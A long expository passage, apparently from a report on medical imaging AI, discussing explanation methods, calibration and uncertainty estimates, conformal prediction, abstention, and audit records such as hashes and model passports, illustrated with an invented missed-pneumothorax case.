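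These methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs start at 0, and the first rises to 1 while the second rises to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one throughout and so determines the score. The game-theory rule gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the score at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. When a radiologist sees two different heatmaps for one result, the heatmaps may therefore differ because the methods define influence differently.

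### Examples, concepts and words

A heatmap marks a location without identifying what is wrong there. Other types of explanation address different questions, and only some are part of the computation that produces the score.

| Explanation | Question it helps to answer | How the system makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Which regions affected the score? | Afterwards, from gradients or altered images |
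| Prototypes | Which learned examples does this region resemble? | While computing the score |
| Similar cases | Which earlier patients had images like this one? | Usually afterwards, by searching a collection |
| Counterfactual image | What would have to look different for the result to change? | Afterwards, usually with a second network |
| Concept test | Does a known sign generally raise the score? | Afterwards, from the network's internal values |
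| Concept bottleneck | Which known signs led to this result? | While computing the score |
| Written text | What reasons could support this result? | With a language model, often with no firm link to the score |

A prototype network learns typical image patches for each diagnosis during training. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) describes a network for mammograms that measures how close each part of a new image is to each stored patch and computes the score from these similarities. The radiologist sees the patch beside the matching region and can dismiss the result if the match is poor. This works only if the patches are specific. *This actually looks like that* (2024) examined a well-known prototype network, ProtoPNet, on images of the eye and found that its prototypes covered almost the entire retina, which is too broad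 for a useful comparison. A network restricted to small patches did better. Retrieved cases have a different weakness, since they may come from patients quite unlike the one being examined.

Counterfactual images are altered versions of the patient's own film. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022), Singla and colleagues measured whether theirs looked realistic, whether they changed the classifier's answer, and whether foreign objects particular to the patient remained. The second check is essential because the image-generating networks in the COVID-19 experiment learned from the two sets of films, not from the model under investigation, so their output might have shown differences that the model never used. DeGrave and colleagues ran the altered films through their models, and the predictions reliably switched.

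Concept-based methods explain results in terms that radiologists use. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), researchers collect images of lung nodules with spiky edges and others with smooth edges. They find the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two groups, then calculate the share of cases in which moving towards "spiky" would raise the cancer score. This is a global explanation, so it shows a radiologist how the model tends to behave but not why it flagged a particular patient. A concept bottleneck is more useful for explaining individual results. The network first estimates a fixed list of signs and then works out the diagnosis from them, so a radiologist who sees a smooth nodule listed as spiky has a specific reason to reject the result. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which only two used a concept bottleneck.

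Systems that combine images and language can also write out their reasons. These explanations read like a colleague's report, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that they may be rationalisations rather than records of how the system reached its answer. The text could name the correct lobe and sign even if the score came from a shortcut. Comparing each statement with the film is still a reasonable way for a clinician to check the diagnosis, but it doesn't show how the model reached it.

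### Interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that people must be able to check the grounds for a model's output, and for that reason opposes explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

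This argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which build a simplified stand-in for the model. Rudin criticizes heatmaps for leaving out too much. In one example, two heatmaps of the same husky photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look almost the same. Both show which pixels influenced the network, but not how it used them.

The alternative is to build models whose reasoning people can follow from the start. Rudin argues that such models need not be less accurate, though many developers assume they must be. Rudin's reason is that many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, so some of them are likely to be understandable. The best evidence comes from tabular data, where three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that takes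 more than 130 inputs. Rudin admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the black-box models they were adapted from.

Blackman and Veerapen object that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. This is true, but developers never search all possible models. A hospital needs to know whether the best interpretable model that someone can build is worse than the best available black box, and only a comparison on the task in question can show this. Rudin suggests two ways to make such comparisons compulsory. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable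 methods are.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compares an interpretable model with an ordinary network of the same type on chest X-rays. The interpretable model cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately and averages the scores, while the ordinary network processes the whole image. The researchers trained both on 223,414 X-rays. The AUC was 0.907 for the interpretable model and 0.908 for the ordinary network, so in this case interpretability barely reduced performance.

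The display colours a square red if it raised the score and blue if it lowered it, so it would still show the evidence that vanished from the Grad-CAM example. Since the final score depends only on the average, a red square over a metal token would prove that something in that square had raised the score.

The design is only partly transparent, however, because the network that scores each square is a black box. A radiologist who sees a red square over the lung still doesn't know whether the network responded to a tumour, a rib or a fault in the image. The model also scores each square separately, so it can't directly compare distant parts of a film, as a radiologist does when she judges the size of the heart against the width of the chest.

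## The case for showing uncertainty, and how it is computed

A radiologist might not need to know what a network responded to in an image if she knew how likely its result was to be wrong. An uncertainty display should show her that likelihood, and supporters think such displays suit the way doctors already work.

### Doubt in medicine

*A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* describes uncertainty as pervasive in medicine and advises clinicians to be open with patients about what they don't know. A radiologist who can't tell whether a shadow is a nodule writes "possible nodule", orders a CT scan or asks a colleague.

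Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued early on that medical AI should be able to return "I don't know" when uncertainty about a patient is high, so that someone can seek another opinion or order more tests. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way of doing this. Kompa and colleagues compare such models to a hurricane forecast that gives only the most likely point of landfall, with no indication of how far off it could be.

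In one example, two patients had similar estimated risks of heart disease, 55% and 65%. But when researchers trained 1,000 simple models, each on a different random resample of the same patient records, the estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. A doctor would have good reason to get more information before acting on the second estimate.

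The best argument for showing uncertainty is that it helps clinicians decide which cases to check most closely. If AI advice is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, a clinician who doesn't know which 10 has to check every case equally hard or let some errors through. If a display marks 20 of the cases as uncertain, and 7 of the 10 errors are among them, the advice is wrong in 35% of the marked cases and fewer than 4% of the others, so she knows where to spend extra time. Such a display could reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance, and nobody would have to understand why the tool makes mistakes. The argument assumes that clinicians respond sensibly to the marks, which only experiments with clinicians can establish. It also assumes that errors are concentrated in the marked cases, which depends on how the software computes uncertainty.

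According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, members of patient groups generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One representative of people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, thought it "ethically mandatory" to share this information with any patient who asked.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, quotes breast radiologist Manisha Bahl's complaint that standard mammography tools give a score for malignancy but no information about how reliable that score is. A score of 0.95 can look like near certainty even when its reliability is unknown.

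### Why a score is not a probability

The raw score from which Grad-CAM starts, here called *z*, can take any value. The software squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with a fixed formula:

score = σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The formula doesn't guarantee that its result is a true probability, even though it looks like one. To find out what a score of 0.8 means, someone has to collect the films that received it and count how many show the finding. If 120 out of 200 do, the true frequency is 60%, and the model is overconfident by 0.2 at that score.

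Overconfidence is common. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on everyday photographs. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high. Their explanation is that training continues to reward confidence after it has stopped correcting mistakes. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, the algorithm can still reduce the penalty it is minimising by pushing the scores closer to 0 or 1. (They stop short of claiming to have proved the cause.)

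The usual summary of the problem is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the cases into bins by score, measure the gap between the average score and the true frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |true frequency in bin − average score in bin|

Take 1,000 films that fall into just two bins:

| Films | Average score | Films with the finding | Gap |
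|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.1 | 80 (10%) | 0 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 120 (60%) | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This average is small, but the clinician would see flags only for the 200 films in the second row, where the scores are poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest that when reliable confidence is essential, one may prefer to use the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.2.

A low ECE doesn't make a tool useful. The finding is present in 200 of the 1,000 films, so a tool that gave every film a score of 0.2 would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help the radiologist identify which films show the finding.

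### Repairing the scores

Developers can correct overconfidence without retraining the network. In the most popular method, temperature scaling, the software divides *z* by a constant T, the "temperature", before squeezing it (*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) uses this as its main benchmark):

calibrated score = σ(z ÷ T)

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a *z* of about 1.39. To correct the score to 0.6, *z* has to shrink to about 0.41, so T must be about 3.4. In practice, the software fits T to labelled cases held out from training.

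The method adjusts only one constant, so it can't fix every pattern of error. In the table, a T of 3.4 would correct the scores of 0.8 but raise the scores of 0.1, which were already right, to 0.34. An older method, Platt scaling, has two constants and computes σ(az + b). With a = 0.73 and b = −0.60, it turns 0.8 into 0.6 and leaves 0.1 unchanged. Guo and colleagues still found the single constant surprisingly effective on most of their datasets of photographs and documents.

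Neither repair changes the order of the films as long as a is positive, so the AUC stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling also leaves a model's accuracy unchanged. The radiologist learns that flags scored 0.8 are right 60% of the time, but she is no better able to tell which of two such flags is false.

The correction is also specific to the patients whose films were used to fit it. *Revisiting the Calibration* cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under dataset shift. Google's mammography tool had a related problem in London, where its threshold was outdated.

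### Hard images and unfamiliar ones

A calibrated score of 0.5 may reflect two different situations. In the first, the image itself is ambiguous. A blurred bedside film may leave it unclear whether a little fluid is present, and training the network on a million more films would not resolve this. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and reducing it requires a better image, such as a CT scan.

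Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data don't determine how the model should treat a case. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored left to right. The image may be sharp, but a network trained on few or no such patients has no sound basis for its output. Nothing forces the score towards 0.5 when an image is unfamiliar, so it may well be 0.98. More training data of the right kind would help.

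An ensemble is one way to detect this. Developers train several networks on the same data, run the film through all of them, and use the average as the score and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Imagine five networks and two films:

| | Scores from the five networks | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Film B | 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

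All five networks give film A a probability near 50%, as they would for a blurred image that resembles many in the training data, but their answers for film B differ. Training pushes the networks towards similar answers on familiar films, but their answers can still differ on films unlike any they were trained on.

Training five large networks takes a lot of computation, but Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one. The software runs the same film through the network repeatedly, perhaps dozens of times. On each run it sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, so each run uses a slightly different network. It then calculates the average and spread of the results, as before.

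Both methods miss errors that the networks share. If all five networks learned from the same films to associate a metal token with pneumonia, they may all give a high score to a healthy patient whose film shows the token. Because they agree, that score would look safe even though it came from a shortcut.

The evidence on which method works best is mixed. Kompa and colleagues say that ensembles and dropout both give good uncertainty estimates on data unlike the training data. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, measured how closely several uncertainty estimates tracked a model's errors in predicting lung cancer from diet, genes and environment. The correlation was 0.68 for entropy, calculated from the model's ordinary output, but only 0.30 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.18 for an ensemble. The last two figures have very wide margins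 of error, and the data were not images, so the study doesn't rule out ensembles, but it does suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume the more elaborate method is better.

Wang and colleagues also try to show where the uncertainty comes from. In one case, their software traced much of the uncertainty about a 71-year-old man to the entry "Smoker: yes", and an oncologist remarked that you would need to know how much he smoked. Such a display could help a clinician decide what to ask next, which a number alone can't. The equivalent for an X-ray is less clear, because individual pixels mean little.

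### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists every diagnosis that remains plausible for an image, whereas a score for one finding doesn't show the alternatives. A procedure called conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate.

Suppose a network divides a total score of 1 among several diagnoses, and a hospital wants sets that include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. The hospital takes 199 past cases with known diagnoses, none of them used in training, and does the following:

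1. For each case, subtract the score of the true diagnosis from 1. A large result means that the network did badly.
2. Sort the 199 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 180th as the cut-off. Say it is 0.7.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis whose score, subtracted from 1, gives 0.7 or less. These are the diagnoses scored at least 0.3.

A patient whose film scores 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.35 for heart failure and 0.10 for cancer gets the set {pneumonia, heart failure}. If the film scores 0.92 for pneumonia, the set is {pneumonia}. If four diagnoses score 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the set is empty, which Kompa and colleagues take to mean that no diagnosis is probable enough.

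The choice of the 180th result comes from a short argument. Add the new patient's own result to the 199, making 200. If this patient is comparable to the earlier ones, the new result is equally likely to land in any of the 200 places in the sorted list. In 180 of those places it doesn't exceed the cut-off, and the set then contains the true diagnosis. And 180 ÷ 200 is 90%. With n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the rule is to take the result in place

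k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

This argument holds even if the network is poor, though a poor network will produce longer lists. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the technique works "without any assumptions at all on the model" and needs only minimal ones about the data.

### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is an average over comparable patients, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 837 of the first group (93%) and 63 of the second (63%), the total is 900, which exactly meets a 90% guarantee. But the set for a patient with a rare condition is much less likely to contain the true diagnosis than the 90% shown on the screen suggests. A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for a group it can identify in advance,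 such as patients X-rayed at the bedside, if it has enough labelled cases from that group.

Conformal prediction can guarantee how often its prediction sets include the correct diagnosis on average across patients, but not for each individual. Kompa and colleagues compare the difference to that between the average five-year survival rate for a cancer and the survival rate for one particular patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can offer a useful guarantee for each individual when the inputs vary continuously, as measurements usually do. So "90%" on a prediction set does not mean that a particular patient has a 90% chance of having one of the listed diagnoses.

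The average also depends on which 199 calibration cases the hospital happened to pick. With that many cases, the true long-run rate would usually be between 86% and 94%, and more cases would narrow the range.

Dataset shift is the most serious limit for radiology. The argument about the 200 places fails if the new patient isn't comparable to the old ones, for instance because the hospital has bought a different scanner. Kompa and colleagues mention an extension for one special case, where the mix of images changes but the relation between image and disease doesn't. To use it, a hospital would have to know that its own shift was of this type.

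Large sets can also make people's decisions worse, according to earlier findings cited in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found that set size is unstable. With a target of 99%, flipping photographs left to right changed the size of the set for 75% of them.

Their remedy is to make several altered copies of each image, such as cropped, shifted or contrast-adjusted versions, and combine the network's outputs for all of them. The software learns how much weight to give each alteration from a batch of labelled images, which is kept separate from the calibration cases to preserve the guarantee. The sets shrank by 10% on average, and by 14% on deliberately corrupted images. For photographs with 1,000 possible labels and a 99% target, the average set fell from about 38 labels to 31. Combining the outputs often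 moved the true label up the ranking, even when it started far down, so the sets needed fewer wrong labels to reach it.

Thirty-one labels is still a long list, though a diagnostic tool would have far fewer than 1,000 to choose from. The team tested the method on pictures of everyday objects, animals and birds, not on medical images. Some of the alterations would need care in a hospital, because flipping a chest X-ray, for example, puts the heart on the wrong side.

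### Returning hard cases to the clinician

A tool can also act on its uncertainty by abstaining, giving no answer and leaving the case to the clinician. Kompa and colleagues describe a simple rule for when to abstain, which assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one, and some amount *c* in between to an abstention. If the chance of error is *e*, the average penalty for answering is also *e*, so the tool should abstain whenever *e* is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.1, it answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. This works only with calibrated scores, because an overconfident tool would underestimate *e* and answer too often. A real rule would also have to treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

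The clinician must be able to see that the tool has abstained. On a display like the one in Mardin, which hides low scores, an abstention would look like a negative result. The framework that Bahl's team presented in late 2026 avoids this by sorting mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Readers' sensitivity was higher with it than with standard AI, but Bahl wants larger studies. Kompa and colleagues would allow a tool that abstains to keep displaying its output with a warning. Hiding the output may be safer, because wrong suggestions strongly swayed the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

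Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, tested abstention for four findings: an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pulmonary oedema and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). They measured uncertainty by the entropy of each score p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. The method is simpler than the formula makes it look, because an entropy limit just withholds scores that are too close to 0.5. For enlarged hearts, the researchers used a limit of 0.58 in two of their three collections of films, which withholds scores between about 0.27 and 0.73. This limit does not withhold a wrong score of 0.98.

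In this first version, the system rejected a film only if all four findings were uncertain, so it accepted a film with three uncertain findings if the fourth was clear. On films from the NIH collection, the AUC for consolidation fell from 0.73 to 0.68 even though the system rejected 43% of cases, so the cases it kept were no easier to rank. On films from the MIMIC-CXR collection, it rejected 3% or less and the AUC barely changed. The researchers had set a default limit of 25% on rejections when choosing the thresholds, but the actual rate was well above that for several findings.

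The revised study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, lets the system abstain on each finding separately. It can report an enlarged heart and leave the effusion on the same film to the radiologist. According to Yesil's November summary, *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (2026), the system's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on NIH films was 0.07 to 0.09 higher for all four findings when it answered 70% of the time than when it always answered, a reduction in error of 25% to 36%. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers' own note on a June draft, gives a slightly wider range of 0.04 to 0.09 and a test set of 11,212 NIH films. The benefit also appeared in two other collections, and when the researchers tested the system on a collection they had left out of training.

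This is better evidence than the first version, particularly because the gain held at a different hospital. But it compares all the cases with the 70% for which the system's uncertainty was lowest, and almost any sensible way of dropping hard cases would improve the average. Yesil's two ranges also imply that the error on the 70% it kept was still roughly a fifth. The radiologist has to judge the other 30% without advice, and whether patients benefit depends on how well she does so.

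An abstention rule can also miss most of a model's errors even when most of the answers it withholds are wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model made 34 errors on 1,000 scans. The rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, so a radiologist would have good reason to take any abstention seriously. But it let the other 22 errors through as reliable answers. A stricter rule catches more errors but also withholds more correct answers. The system in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* rejected 442 of 2,303 images (19%) with a cut-off of 0.8 on a confidence score from Monte Carlo dropout.

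Researchers are looking for better signals than the score itself. In *DEGRE*, Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a system to tell an ensemble's right answers from its wrong ones. Across twelve sets of medical images, it reduced a measure that combines error at every level of abstention by 68% compared with a standard ensemble. *AdURA-Net* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that can answer "uncertain". The model was right in 95% of the cases where it gave a confident answer, but it recognised only 47% of the cases labelled uncertain.

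For some patients, the uncertainty signal may even be reversed. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that models combining several types of clinical data assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to incorrect ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. The usual summary figures hid this, much as the ECE of 0.04 hid the gap of 0.2. A clinician who trusted such a display would check correct predictions more closely than incorrect ones.

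An abstention rule that works well where it was developed may need adjusting elsewhere. The ensemble in *Calibrated Selective Prediction Using Deep Ensembles* (2026) was well calibrated on data from its original source, but its thresholds for abstaining transferred poorly to outside data, and the study recommends recalibrating them locally before any clinical use. To do this, a hospital needs a few hundred of its own recent cases with confirmed diagnoses, and someone to repeat the recalibration when the scanners, the patients or the model change.

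## The case for testing and records over explanations

A hospital that has confirmed diagnoses for its recent cases can use them to recalibrate a tool and to count how often the tool is right on the hospital's own patients. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that accuracy results like these are the proper grounds for trust, and that explaining each output adds little.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

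The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019 by comparing AI to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. London writes that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine (quoted in Blackman and Veerapen). Doctors accept them when the evidence shows that patients benefit. According to Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), London concludes that hospitals should hold AI to the same standard as other treatments, preferably by testing it in randomised trials. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, calls London's argument the best objection to its own position.

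London also thinks that well-conducted tests are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain their results. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

Another objection to relying on explanations is that if a hospital chooses a less accurate tool because it is explainable, some patients will go undiagnosed. This objection is strong where the explainable tool is less accurate, but MedicalPatchNet showed that it doesn't have to be. It also doesn't apply to heatmaps that software adds afterwards, since these don't change the model's accuracy.

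Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist, objects that heatmaps may make clinicians trust a tool too much. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. In a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that people over-trust AI when they think it can do something they can't or expect it to reduce a risk, and that both are common in emergency and intensive care. Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when it displayed its formula than when it was a black box.

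Boris Babic and colleagues say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Users seem to understand the model better, but the black box still makes the prediction.

Ghassemi still thinks auditors should use explanations to find a model's flaws, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the COVID-19 models. Doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs.

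### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A lithium tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, replies to London that a drug may affect two people differently, but only because the people differ. An adaptive AI system, by contrast, keeps learning after approval and can change its own workings. A locked system doesn't, but the data it receives may still change. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, use the term "update problem" for the regulator's question of whether approval should cover only the version it examined or later versions too. They recommend continuous monitoring over detailed advance plans for future changes.

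Grote adds that trial results for AI transfer less well than those for drugs, because dataset shift can ruin a model's performance even at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images there unusable. (Grote concedes that philosophers also dispute how far drug trials carry over to ordinary patients.)

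Blackman and Veerapen answer that problems like this come from the algorithm and its training data, and that people can find them by examining how developers built the model, without explaining its outputs. A related objection to the lithium comparison is that a doctor can withhold lithium from a patient unlike those in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can also compare a patient with the people in a model's training data.

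Both sides have a point. A heatmap wouldn't have improved the lighting in Thailand, but the clinician can make Blackman and Veerapen's comparison only if someone has recorded who was in the training data. Similarly, a trial tests one version of a tool, at one threshold, on images from particular scanners. To rely on that trial a year later, a hospital has to know which of these have changed. For a drug, the name and dose are usually enough, but for an AI tool the hospital needs an audit trail. The best reply to London is therefore an argument for better records as much as for explanations.

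Relying on records leaves some objections unanswered. Stier points out that success in a population doesn't prove that a system will work for the next patient, and Grote worries that clinicians who know only a tool's track record will defer to it. The first problem also applies to drugs such as lithium. The second is more serious, because a clinician who disagrees with the tool's flag on a film learns nothing about that film from a trial.

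### What goes on record

Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Passport*, describe software that collects such records while developers work. They built it for ProCAncer-I, a European project on prostate MRI, and demonstrated it on a model that outlines lesions, using data from more than 14,300 patients. A similar record for a chest X-ray tool would cover these stages:

| Stage | What to record | What someone can check later |
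|---|---|---|
| Images | Hospitals, scanners, dates, exclusions and reasons | Whether the training patients resemble the hospital's own |
| Labels | Each label, who or what produced it, and any corrections | Whether the labels deserve belief |
| Split | Which patients supplied training films and which supplied test films | Whether the test was fair |
| Dataset version | A version number and a hash, or digital fingerprint | Whether anyone has changed the files |
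| Training | Code version, image processing and settings | Whether someone else can rebuild the model |
| Testing | Results overall and by subgroup | For whom the model works badly |
| Release | Version, threshold, intended patients and approver | Who allowed what, and on what evidence |
| Use | Input, model version, output, display and clinician's response | What happened to one patient |

The label record should include the labellers' experience. Kalokyri and colleagues note that the skill of the radiologists who outline lesions can affect the model.

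The training and test data have to contain different patients, not just different X-rays. If one person's X-rays are in both, the model can do well by recognising that person's ribs or pacemaker. Splitting the data by patient can still fail if the same person is recorded under two identities. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) presents software that looks for such duplicates by comparing numerical summaries of brain scans, then passes likely matches to a reviewer.

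For records of training, *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026) offers a useful model from clinical trial reporting, another regulated field. Each run of its software saves the settings, the program versions, and hashes of the input files and results, so a reviewer can tell which inputs produced a given output. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes something like an ingredients list for AI systems. Its sample entry for a cancer-risk model gives the version (1.4.2), a hash, the edition of the cancer registry that supplied the training data, and the hardware.

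*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) shows what happens without such records. It examined a small research project comparing AI models that write reports on chest X-rays. The project was supposed to test two sets of instructions, but all 60 requests to one model had used a third. The 30 X-ray studies came from only 28 patients, and nobody had recorded whether they belonged to the source collection's training or test portion. The log marked two empty files as successes. Kozłowski could correct the arithmetic from the surviving files, but the planned experiment had never been run, and Kozłowski withdrew the original claims.

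### What a hash can and cannot show

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The most common method in these proposals, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code as the first.

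To identify a version of a dataset, the software hashes every film and label file, then hashes the list of those hashes. If someone later removes a film or changes one label from "effusion" to "normal", the final hash will no longer match the original.

Logs need extra protection because they keep growing. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

code for entry n = hash(entry n + code for entry n − 1)

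Suppose someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000. Its code changes, so the codes for entry 501 and every later entry no longer fit. Recalculating all 9,501 codes would hide the change unless an outsider already holds a copy of the latest one. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) similarly criticises ordinary server logs because the organisation that writes the log also controls the system that could alter it. The paper proposes instead that a security chip sign each entry with a key that never leaves the chip.

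None of this shows that the original entry was true. If a radiologist labels a pneumothorax film "normal" by mistake, the hash can only show that the label hasn't changed since. A hash also can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one, because saving a film in a different format and replacing it with another patient's both change the code.

Kozłowski found that four of the X-rays used a file format in which low values mean white instead of black. The software ignored this, so the models received the images with black and white reversed. Hashes of the original files would still have matched, because those files were intact. An audit trail therefore needs a hash of the image that reaches the model, and someone still has to look at that image.

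### A missed pneumothorax, one year later

In an invented case, a man with chest pain has an X-ray in an emergency department at 2:10 one March night. The physician reports it as normal and sends him home. He returns the next day with a large pneumothorax, and a year later he sues. His lawyer runs the original film through the hospital's AI tool, which gives pneumothorax a score of 0.81 and draws a box around the top of the right lung, so the physician appears to have ignored a correct flag.

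But the manufacturer has updated the tool twice since then. To find out what happened that night, the hospital needs records from several systems:

| Question | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | Model hash in the log of use, matched to the release file | Version 3.1, not the current 3.3 |
| Which image did it receive? | Hash of the processed image, checked against the archived film | The same film, correctly processed |
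| What was the threshold? | Dated settings file | 0.50 |
| What was the score? | Log of use | 0.46 |
| What was on the screen? | Display log | No flag and no score, from 2:14 |
| What did the clinician do? | Viewer and reporting logs | Opened the film at 2:11 and the AI result at 2:16, and signed a normal report at 2:19 |

There was no flag for the physician to override. This could change the outcome of the case, given how mock jurors treated radiologists who missed what an AI had found.

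The hospital can check the logged score by running version 3.1 on the archived film, if the manufacturer has kept that version. The result should be 0.46, though it may differ slightly if the hardware has changed. For this reason, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* recommends also logging the device, the software version and the numerical precision. But its list, which isn't specific to medicine, omits the threshold, the display and the clinician's response, so a log that followed it exactly would leave half of the table blank.

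Even complete records are hard to use if they are scattered across the manufacturer's server, the image archive and the reporting system. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a hash-chained log that records every step of a workflow in a common format, so a reviewer can start from one conclusion and trace the evidence for it. A hospital would need at least a shared case number and synchronized clocks across these systems to do this.

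If the model's hash were missing, nobody could fairly conclude that the wrong version had run. Kozłowski likewise distinguishes an absent record, which limits what anyone can claim, from a record that proves a mismatch. The logs also can't show whether the physician looked carefully at the top of the right lung, or whether the pneumothorax was visible enough that a competent reader should have seen it. Other experts would have to judge its visibility from the film, preferably without knowing how the case ended.

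### Datasheets, model cards and the medical algorithmic audit

Few clinicians will read a log, so developers also write summaries. A datasheet describes how the developers collected a dataset, whom it includes, and how they processed and labelled it. A model card describes a model, including its version, purpose and performance. If a datasheet shows that only 2% of the training films came from children, a children's hospital has reason to be careful with the model.

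Kalokyri and colleagues object that people usually write these documents by hand after the work is finished, in forms that computers can't easily compare. Kozłowski adds that such documents describe the intended system, which may differ from the one that ran. A summary is therefore most useful when each statement points to an underlying record.

Someone also has to look for faults. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure for doing so. The team includes Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, so it gives a good idea of what critics of explanations want instead. It has five steps:

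1. **Scoping:** define what the tool is for, what benefit it should bring, and which errors would be intolerable.
2. **Mapping:** follow a case through the clinic, list what could go wrong, and rank the risks by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are.
3. **Collecting evidence:** gather the datasheets, model cards, test data and earlier evaluations.
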